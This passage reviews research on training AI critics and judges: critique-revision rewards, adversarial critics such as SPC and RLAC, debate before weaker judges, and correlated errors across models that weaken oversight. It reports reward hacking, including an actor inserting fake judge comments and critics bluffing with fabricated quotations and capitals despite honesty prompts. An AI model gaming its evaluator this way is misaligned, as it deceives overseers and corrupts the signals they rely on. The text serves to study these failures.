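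Kim, Khalifa and colleagues examined this dependence in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*. They used 1,000 requests from *WritingBench* (2025), a benchmark in which a fine-tuned critic model rates each piece of writing from 1 to 10. For each request, they replaced a small critic with a larger one while keeping the actor and its first answer fixed. A gpt-oss-120B judge rated the quality of the critique without seeing the revision. It also rated how fully the revision followed the critique. The table shows the average changes on a ten-point scale.

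| Actor | Critic size | Critique quality | Critique carried out | Improvement in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B → 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B → 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B → 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B → 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B → 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The larger critics always wrote better-looking critiques, but the two smaller Qwen actors carried them out less fully. One request was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters and themes. The 8B critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the 8B actor made most of those changes. The 32B critic suggested coordinated changes to the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique got a higher quality score, 9.00 against 8.33, but the actor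 adopted only scattered pieces of it and scored 3.50 for carrying it out, compared with 8.75 for the 8B critic's suggestions. Kim and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the problem, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are generally better.

The answers improved slightly more with the larger critic in every row. On the 100-point scale of the later experiments, the gain for Qwen3-8B is about 0.9 points, which isn't negligible compared with the effects of training a critic. Using a larger actor mattered more, improving the answer by an extra 0.31 to 0.56 points out of ten with the critique fixed. Some of that gain probably doesn't come from the critique, since a larger model should also revise better without one.

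### Scoring the critique and the revision together

Kim and colleagues' reward, TAIScore, is meant to give a critique credit only for improvements it caused. The judge reads the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision, and gives four diagnostic scores from 1 to 10:

- Critique quality: is the critique specific, important, actionable and faithful to the answer?
- Uptake: did the actor follow it?
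- Targeted gain: did the revision improve what the critique addressed?
- Faithfulness: do the critique and revision still fit the request?

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, which alone serves as the reward. No formula combines the four diagnostics into this score. Their purpose is to make the judge address each question before scoring.

Suppose a critique of the basil answer recommends only a friendlier tone, but the actor's revision also happens to remove the advice to keep basil in the fridge. RCO would reward the critique if the judge preferred the revision. A TAIScore judge should give the critique a low score, because it didn't lead to the important improvement.

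The critic, Qwen3-8B, writes four critiques of each answer, and the actor revises the answer once for each. GRPO turns the four scores into advantages $A_i$ and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} A_i \log \kappa(c_i \mid x, y_0)\right]$$

where $\kappa$ is the critic, $x$ the request and $y_0$ the original answer. All four critiques concern the same answer and go to the same actor, so an easy request or a capable actor doesn't by itself favor any of them.

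### Training the actor too

The actor, also Qwen3-8B, then learns from its own revisions. It revises each answer once using the trained critic's advice, and a judge that doesn't see the critique compares the two versions. Kim and colleagues keep pairs in which the judge prefers the revision $y_1$ to the original $y_0$, and train the actor with the DPO loss

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_0 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_0 \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

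Here $\pi$ is the actor in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the update, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss falls as the actor becomes more likely to write the revised version and less likely to write the original. The critique doesn't appear in the loss, so the actor learns to write the revised version on the first attempt.

As the actor improves, the critic's advice can go out of date, so Kim and colleagues alternate between updating the critic and the actor for three rounds. Each round uses 2,000 requests for the critic and 2,000 preference pairs for the actor. The other versions use the same totals in a single stage.

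The table gives WritingBench results on a 100-point scale. The middle column shows how much one revision improved the original actor's answers. The last column shows the score of the trained actor's own answers.

| Critic and its reward | Gain from one revision | Actor after training |
|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 72.33 |
| Untrained gpt-oss-120B critic | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| 8B critic, critique quality only | +1.90 | 75.18 |
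| 8B critic, improvement only | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| 8B critic, TAIScore, alternating with the actor | – | 76.72 |

The full procedure raised the actor's score by 4.39 points, but 3.08 of those points came with an untrained critic. Training the critic with TAIScore added 0.55, and alternating added another 0.76. The experiment doesn't show how much the actor would have gained from training on revisions made without any critique.

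The standard deviations in the last column are at most 0.14, but they come from generating answers three times with each trained actor. They don't include differences between training runs, so the smaller gaps are less certain than they look.

TAIScore may beat the improvement-only reward only partly because it assigns credit better. The improvement-only judge gives just 0, 0.5 or 1, without reasoning first. Four critiques will often get the same score on that scale, which gives GRPO no training signal. RCO avoids most such ties by averaging ten judgements, so this comparison doesn't show that TAIScore is better than RCO.

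The benefit of alternating is also hard to attribute to updating the critic, because the actor trains on fresh revisions of its current answers in each round, which could help even if the critic stayed the same. Running three rounds of actor training with a frozen critic would separate the two effects. Li and colleagues' results with a frozen critic give some independent support for updating the critic.

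On DeepResearch-Gym, which tests research reports, the share of reference points that the actor's reports covered rose from 71.9% to 73.5% with the untrained critic, to 75.2% with TAIScore and to 76.1% with alternation. This measure is less subjective than an overall rating, though a model still judges which points are covered.

### Does the content of the critique matter?

Kim and colleagues tested whether the actor was using the critiques or just benefiting from a second attempt. Revising without a critique raised the score by 0.97 points, and a generic request to improve the answer raised it by 1.01. TAIScore critiques raised it by 2.78 points when they were written for the answer being revised, but by only 0.55 when they were taken from other answers. Because mismatched critiques helped less than no critique, revising without one is the fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the critique's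 content accounted for about 1.8 of the 2.78 points. The content of the untrained 120B critic's critiques added only about 0.5 points.

The critic also worked best with the actor it had trained with. Critics trained with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B raised a Qwen3-8B actor's final score by 2.29 and 2.75 points, compared with 3.63 for the critic trained with Qwen3-8B. The other two also did worse than the untrained 120B model. They might have learned to give advice suited to weaker actors, or learned less in general because those actors could carry out fewer of their suggestions.

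### What agreement between two judges can establish

The same gpt-oss-120B model scored the critiques and selected the actor's training pairs. To see whether the reward reflected that model's quirks, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore four critiques and revisions for each of 200 requests. The two judges chose the same best candidate for 89.5% of requests.

That figure counts the judges as agreeing if they shared any first-place candidate, including ties. Random scoring would produce agreement on 25% of requests if neither judge ever gave ties, and on 83% if each always had two candidates tied for first. Agreement on pairs is more informative, and the judges agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both had a preference, compared with 50% by chance. The critiques came from the untrained critic, so the test can't show whether the critic learned to exploit gpt-oss-120B's weaknesses during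 training.

Agreement between judges shows that a ranking doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but the ranking can still be wrong because judges can share a bias. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 37.9% of invalid proofs and gpt-oss-120B rejected 38.7%. Each accepted more than 60% of them, so the two models must have agreed on the wrong verdict for at least 23%.

Judgments of writing are more open to a shared bias, because there is no proof to check. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five model judges with three human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. Scores for how natural the language was correlated at 0.36 among the models and 0.36 among the humans, but at only 0.21 between models and humans. For whether an answer met checkable requirements, the correlation between models and humans was 0.42, close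 to the 0.47 among humans. Averaging several judges' scores didn't solve the problem, because the average moved toward what the models had in common.

*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small study of human rights cases, where three model judges agreed with one another much more than the human annotators did. A second model judge is therefore a weak substitute for people on subjective tasks. WritingBench's critic model agrees with people 83% of the time, according to *LongWriter-Zero* (2025).

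The best evidence for TAIScore comes from human judges. Three students compared answers to 50 WritingBench requests without knowing which actor wrote them, and Kim and colleagues took the majority choice. The students preferred the actor trained with the TAIScore critic to the original actor on 42 requests and the original on 3. They also preferred it to the actor trained with the untrained 120B critic by 35 to 7, and preferred the alternating version to the single-stage one by 36 to 5. These margins are unlikely to be due to chance, and they are surprisingly large for differences of less than a point on WritingBench. The students saw only the actors' answers, so their choices support the training procedure as a whole but don't show whether the critiques were accurate.

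## What do critics learn from models that oppose them?

An opposing model can show a critic errors that the critic doesn't yet catch, and it can be rewarded when the critic's complaints are false. Critics have learned to find real errors this way when an outside check settled each dispute. When a weaker model settled the disputes, the model being critiqued learned to give better answers, but the critic often learned to bluff.

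### What an opponent adds

A critic that trains with a cooperative actor is trained only on the errors the actor happens to make. If the actor gets 30 of 100 answers wrong and the critic already catches 90% of those errors, only three answers contain an error the critic still has to learn to catch. Rewarding an opponent for fooling the critic encourages it to produce many more such errors. McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant bugs for much the same purpose.

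The incentives also differ. A critic rewarded for revisions succeeds when the actor does, so a false complaint doesn't lower its reward if the revision is still right. When the critic faces an opponent that gains from its mistakes, false complaints can lower its reward, depending on how training determines which of them was right.

### Hiding errors in correct solutions

In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B to play against each other. One copy, the "sneaky generator", receives a problem and the beginning of a correct solution, and rewrites the latest step to make it subtly wrong. The other copy, the critic, receives the solution so far and outputs an analysis of the latest step and a verdict on whether it is correct. In the pencil problem, the sneaky generator might change the correct step "72 − 15 = 57" to "the shop sells 15 pencils from each box,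 so 72 − 45 = 27".

Some rewritten steps are harmless, so the method screens them before the critic judges them. The model that wrote the original solution finishes it several times from the original step and several times from the rewritten one. The rewritten step counts as wrong only if the model reaches the correct answer at least 75% of the time from the original and never from the rewrite.

| Outcome | Sneaky generator's reward | Critic's reward |
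|---|---|---|
| The rewritten step fails the screening | −1 | – |
| The critic catches the error | −1 | +1 |
| The critic approves the step | +1 | −1 |

The critic also has to judge unaltered correct steps, so it can't win by rejecting everything.

Who was right therefore depends indirectly on an answer key. The strict threshold keeps the labels fairly accurate, but it also discards any real error that the solving model sometimes recovers from. The penalty for failed rewrites was essential. Before reinforcement learning, 21.5% of the sneaky generator's rewrites caused the solving model to fail, but after one round of training without the penalty, only 12.1% did.

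Both copies begin with supervised fine-tuning on PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled individual steps of mathematical solutions. The game needs no new human labels, but the critic's starting ability depends on about 21,800 critiques that Chen and colleagues filtered using the PRM800K labels.

In the first round, the two fine-tuned models played each other, and both then trained on the results. The improved sneaky generator won only 13.2% of its games against the improved critic. Training on those games as well lowered the critic's score on ProcessBench from 76.8 to 72.0, possibly because the critic could learn little from such one-sided games. Chen and colleagues instead matched the improved sneaky generator with the original critic, against which it won 32.5% of games. They trained the original critic on the data from both rounds, and its score reached 77.7.

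The table gives the percentage of steps that the critic judged correctly. Each benchmark contains equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, so guessing would score 50.

| Benchmark | Before the game | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench, all steps | 70.8 | 76.8 | 77.7 |
| PRM800K, correct steps | 67.8 | 59.4 | 74.8 |
| PRM800K, wrong steps | 74.2 | 86.1 | 76.9 |
| DeltaBench, correct steps | 45.9 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
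| DeltaBench, wrong steps | 64.0 | 49.3 | 52.8 |

Untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 62.8 on ProcessBench. Supervised fine-tuning added 8.0 points, and the game added another 6.9. The averages also rose on the other two benchmarks, from 71.0 to 75.8 on PRM800K and from 54.9 to 60.5 on DeltaBench.

Most of the improvement on those two benchmarks came from approving correct steps. On PRM800K, the critic got 7.0 points better at judging correct steps and 2.7 points better at judging wrong ones. On DeltaBench, which uses the long solutions of reasoning models, it caught fewer errors after the game than before. The sneaky generator's errors came from shorter solutions and may have been too different from the ones in DeltaBench.

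The critic can also make another model rewrite any step the critic rejects as it works through a problem. This raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on a 500-problem subset of MATH from 78.0% to 83.0%. A majority vote over five solutions reached 82.0% without a critic, and combining the two methods reached 85.2%. The solving model receives only the rejection, so these results don't show whether the critic's explanations help.

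### Naming the likeliest flaw

SPC needs a correct solution to insert an error into. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in November 2025), the critic instead looks for flaws in the actor's own answers. It identifies the one thing most likely to be wrong, such as a false claim in a biography or an input that would make a program fail. An external validator then checks whether the flaw is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the actor gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

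The method rests on the fact that an answer is fully correct only if it meets the requirement it is most likely to fail. Let $R(s,a,c)$ be 1 if answer $a$ to request $s$ meets requirement $c$, and 0 otherwise. Training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,c)\right]$$

where the actor $\pi$ writes the answer and the critic $\kappa$ chooses the requirement. A perfect critic would always choose a requirement that the answer fails, if there was one, so a single check would do the work of checking them all. A real critic misses some flaws, and the actor then earns the full reward for a flawed answer.

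For biographies, the actor writes ten versions per person and the critic names four suspect claims in each. The validator confirms that each claim appears in the sentence the critic cites, so the critic can't invent a claim and then refute it. It then compares the claim with Wikipedia. Both models then train with DPO. The critic learns to prefer real errors to false alarms, and the actor learns to prefer biographies that passed the check to those that failed.

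The table shows results for Qwen3-8B writing eight-sentence biographies of 50 people who weren't in the training data. The facts are averages per biography.

| Training | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

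RLAC did slightly better than checking every fact, with 5.7 times fewer checks. The reduction is unsurprising, because an eight-sentence biography contains about 30 facts and RLAC checks only four suspect ones. Wu and colleagues repeated the training three times with the smaller Qwen3-4B, and the share of correct facts averaged 0.831 for RLAC and 0.793 for checking every fact. The standard deviations were below 0.02, so the difference is probably real. However, the fact checker used in training also supplied the final scores, so an actor that learned to exploit the checker's mistakes would appear to improve.

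The critic has to keep learning. When Wu and colleagues froze the critic, the Qwen3-4B actor's share of correct facts was slightly higher than in the matching run with a learning critic (0.825 compared with 0.817), but only because the actor wrote less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, compared with 21.6 when the critic kept learning. The validator matters even more. When it gave random verdicts, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, just below the untrained model's 0.619.

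For code, the critic proposes an input that should make the actor's program fail. The validator runs both that program and a reference program on the input and compares the outputs. Training with RLAC on 2,000 problems raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's average score over nine benchmarks from 55.1 to 56.6, while ordinary reinforcement learning on about 22,000 problems reached 55.9. RLAC ran 192,000 tests in training, compared with 7.86 million for ordinary reinforcement learning, though Wu and colleagues point out that unit tests take little compute and that the difficulty is knowing which ones to run.

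Another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote the reference programs, and Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed the dataset's original tests. These programs decide disputes, but they can still contain bugs that the tests missed. If the actor's program has the same bug as the reference, their outputs match and the critic loses even though it found a real flaw. References written by GPT-4o led to similar improvements, which makes it less likely that the gains depended on using the same model family.

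### Are lies harder to defend than to expose?

Many tasks have no validator, so it would be useful if an argument between two models could show which one is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method that trains two models to argue before a judge, which might be a person or a weaker model. The method relies on the truth being easier to defend than a falsehood.

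In the pencil problem, an actor that answers 9 has to defend the claim that the shop sold 15 pencils from every box, and the critic only has to point to the sentence that contradicts it. If the actor answers 19, the critic has to make up a flaw. In either case, the judge can check the single point in dispute without being able to solve the problem. If judges do this reliably, honest answers win more often and training makes them more likely.

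One objection is that an actor can hide its error. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Beth Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest debater can split its argument into many parts and hide the flaw in one that is as hard to check as the original question. The critic may know the argument is flawed but be unable to show the judge where.

Another objection is that debate rewards whatever convinces the judge. If confident language or length sways the judge, a debater may learn to use them more easily than it learns mathematics. The critic has a particular incentive to use them because it is usually rewarded when the judge rejects the actor's answer. If that answer is right, the critic can win only by misleading the judge.

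Early attempts to train debaters produced no significant gain, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training debaters through self-play made judges more accurate. The debaters argued for assigned answers to reading-comprehension questions, so the experiment didn't test whether debate improves a model's own answers.

### Debate before a weaker judge

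Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested that at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The actor and the critic are the same model, from the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash, given two different prompts. The actor solves competition mathematics problems, and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays frozen.

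The experiments compare four kinds of training:

- The baseline is ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge reads only the actor's solution.
- In the main form of debate, the critic reads the solution and replies before the judge decides.
- A longer form lets the actor answer the critique.
- An answer key replaces the judge, which gives a rough upper limit on what the other methods could achieve.

The judge votes eight times on each debate. The actor's reward is its share of the votes, $r$, and the critic's is $1-r$. Both players also have reasoning that neither the judge nor the other player sees. Critiques have a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for exceeding it.

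Outside the upper-limit run, the answer key plays no part in training, so the judge alone decides who was right. The researchers use the key to measure how well the judge is doing, with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and $c$ and $d$ are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

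Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) as training proceeds. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 84% and its MCC is 0.61. If the actor then learns to make wrong answers convincing, the judge might accept 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. Accuracy falls only to 72%, because most answers are right, but MCC falls to 0.20.

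### Did debate reduce reward hacking?

In the baseline, the actor's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined, and the judge's MCC fell steadily. The actor had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

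With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the actor's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. The actor didn't show the same hacking behaviours, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Peak accuracy on held-out problems was 72.6% for the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key.

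The actor started slightly below the judge's accuracy of 66.7%, so the baseline alone produced most of the improvement. Avoiding the later decline probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training then.

The evidence that debate has the higher peak is limited to three baseline runs, four debate runs with different word limits or prompts, and one run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent.

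Slower learning may also explain some of the debate runs' stability. They used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the actor to solve problems, so the actor might have taken longer to discover how to fool the judge. Slower learning wouldn't easily explain the higher peak, and accuracy stayed level from about 40% of the way through training. But a baseline with the lower learning rate would show how much of the stability comes from the critic.

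Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster reward hacking, and making the actor write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

Reward hacking may be hard to prevent partly because it transfers so easily to new problems. The gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was much smaller when the rewards came from a model judge than when they came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, while mathematical skills are more specific.

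### What the critic learned

The critic learned to point out steps that the actor had skipped or failed to justify, and these criticisms convinced the judge. It also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did. Most versions of its prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode that instruction. A prompt to make the best case against the solution led to the same behaviour.

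This result is expected given the incentives. At peak accuracy, about three in four of the actor's answers are right, so in most debates the critic has no wrong answer to expose. RLAC's critic faces a similar problem, but its validator doesn't reward false alarms, whereas a critic in debate is rewarded for a false alarm whenever the judge believes it.

In a commentary with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say this matters less than it seems, because they would deploy only the actor's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a lawyer who has to argue one side, and say the critic may even lie, as long as the actor learns to give correct answers. That is a reasonable way to train actors, but it means debate isn't a reliable way to train a critic whose critiques people will read.

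Debate depends heavily on restraining the critic, in this case with word limits. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and the actor's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that players in debate training will learn to hack the judge unless something restricts them. But the limits may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

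In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to judge the actor's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for judging them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the frozen judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to give useful feedback, or too resistant to changing its verdict. Either way, a critic can recognise errors without being able to persuade a weak judge of them.

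### Weaker judges and dishonest debaters

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic then mostly bluffed. It made up quotations from the actor's solution, falsely claimed that the actor had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals. The judge often accepted the made-up quotations, whereas RLAC's validator automatically rejects them.

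The judge's MCC held up best when the actor could reply to the critique, less well with a critique alone, and worst with no critic. With a reply, the actor also became nearly as accurate as it did in the main debate experiment with the stronger judge. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, so the benefit didn't come from a more honest discussion. In preliminary tests with the stronger judge, a reply made no difference.

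In another test, the actor was instructed to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower but rose during training to roughly the same peak as before, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. With the weakened judge, accuracy recovered even when the critic was also instructed to mislead. The result supports the idea that lies are hard to defend, at least for the actor. The test is mild, though, because a model prompted to mislead will probably stop more easily than one that learned to mislead in training.

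### Does the critic need to be trained?

In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training without updating any weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model judged them. The group selected the solutions that the judge rated highest to imitate training the actor, and the most damaging critiques to imitate training the critic.

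On coding problems, choosing solutions by the judge's rating alone lowered accuracy, because the judge overrated some wrong programs. Adding an unselected critique to each solution eliminated this drop. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference on coding problems or the other two kinds of task.

This seems to conflict with the RLAC results and with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. The most likely explanation is that selection applies much less pressure than training. In RLAC's coding experiment, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds as the actor adapted, while a learning critic's share stayed above 39%. An actor that doesn't learn can't adapt to a fixed critic in this way. The main Arcadia Alignment experiments also covered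 only 28 problems, too few to detect small effects.

### Truth or persuasion?

Other debate experiments found persuasion to be a bigger problem. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work that trained Qwen3-30B on easier mathematics problems. The actor's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly won with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. They think the starting model had already largely mastered those problems, which would have left the critic few real errors to find.

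Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate without training the models and left the critic free to agree with the actor. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in five of eight pairings of models and tasks, mainly by helping it reject wrong answers. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge was able to check the critic's arguments instead of summarising them.

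Even then, the judges relied heavily on the critic. In three pairs of models, the judge's recall was 25 to 41 percentage points lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right. Part of this gap is probably because critics make more mistakes on hard problems, which are also harder for the judge. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judges were probably mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict. A critic in training could exploit such a judge by always claiming to have found an error.

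More elaborate rules might make deception harder, but models also have to be able to learn them. Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate, which is meant to solve the problem of hidden flaws. One model splits its claim into parts, the other estimates the probability that each part is true, and the first then picks the part where it thinks the estimate is most mistaken. With Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, neither side clearly improved. In a sample debate, the estimates stayed near 50%, and the parts often had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn through reinforcement learning. But models this small could barely follow the procedure, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the design would reward honesty in stronger ones.

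In these experiments, the argument for debate has held up better for the actor than for the critic. The actor's wrong answers face criticism, but the critic usually speaks last and can win with a claim that nobody checks. All of the debate training that improved answers was on mathematics, where a judge can in principle work out the solution itself. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to detect on subjective tasks, where they haven't yet tested debate.

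## How often do different models make the same mistake?

Different models make the same mistakes far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and more accurate models seem to share more of them. Choosing models from different developers usually reduces this overlap only a little. Most of this evidence comes from questions with fixed answers, and much less comes from critiques of long outputs.

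### When a second opinion helps

A second model can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. When two critics misread the pencil problem in the same way, their agreement looks the same as agreement on a correct answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often this happens. Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and let $E_2$ be the same for the second model. Their error rates on false claims are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The false-agreement rate, FA, is the chance that both variables are 1, which equals the average of their product. Covariance is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, so

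$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(E_1, E_2)$$

The correlation $\rho$ is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\text{FA} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%:

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better model's errors that the other catches |
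|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 2.1% | 57% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better model accepts only 5% of false claims. The correlation between the two models' errors can't reach 1, because they make different numbers of errors.

A modest correlation of 0.25 quadruples false agreement in this example. Its relative effect is smaller for weaker models. If both models accept 30% of false claims, independent errors produce 9% false agreement, and a correlation of 0.25 adds 5.3 points. If both accept 5%, independent errors produce 0.25%, and the same correlation adds 1.2 points. Correlation therefore accounts for a larger share of false agreement as models improve.

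### Do better models share more errors?

Measuring this takes some care, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time agree on at least 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

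Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the chance for two independent models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Two models that choose different wrong answers count as disagreeing.

The team sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy on two sets of multiple-choice questions. It then compared each model with models in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

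All nine judge models in the study also gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the team controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they picked wrong answers at random. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors were also strongly correlated in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés suited jobs.

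Kim and colleagues then used regression to see what predicted this agreement. On HELM, having the same developer added about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added 7 points and sharing an architecture added 8. Higher accuracy also increased agreement there, but less than on HELM.

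Some of these shared mistakes may reflect the questions more than the models. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so those it misses may have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Faulty keys don't seem to explain everything, though. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates by 15 small models, whose average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by measures that limit the influence of extreme values. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing those questions barely changed the models' shared error.

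The figure for forecasts is higher but harder to interpret. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

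Subtracting the same outcome from two models' forecasts makes their errors correlate, even if the forecasts are unrelated. For example, if half the events happen and the forecasts vary independently around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the errors would correlate at $0.25/(0.25+0.04) = 0.86$. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models forecast similarly. Their shared bias is stronger evidence, since all three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 points on average.

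### Does a different model family help?

If similar training causes shared errors, a second model from another family should be a better check than one from the same family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets covering simple facts, common misconceptions, reading comprehension, logical implication and film reviews. Pairs of models from the same family were within-family, and all other pairs were cross-family.

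The team obtained each model's verdict in two ways. The first was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. The second was a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's internal activations. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, while a logistic probe fits a logistic regression to the same data. Only the probes learned from labeled claims.

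The models' answers leaned toward "Yes", so the team adjusted them to accept as many claims as the probes did. After this adjustment, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims according to their answers and 9.1% according to mass-mean probes. Nearly all of this drop came from the probes' higher accuracy. The part of false agreement that independent errors would produce, $p_1p_2$, fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

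The comparison between families used the probes:

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

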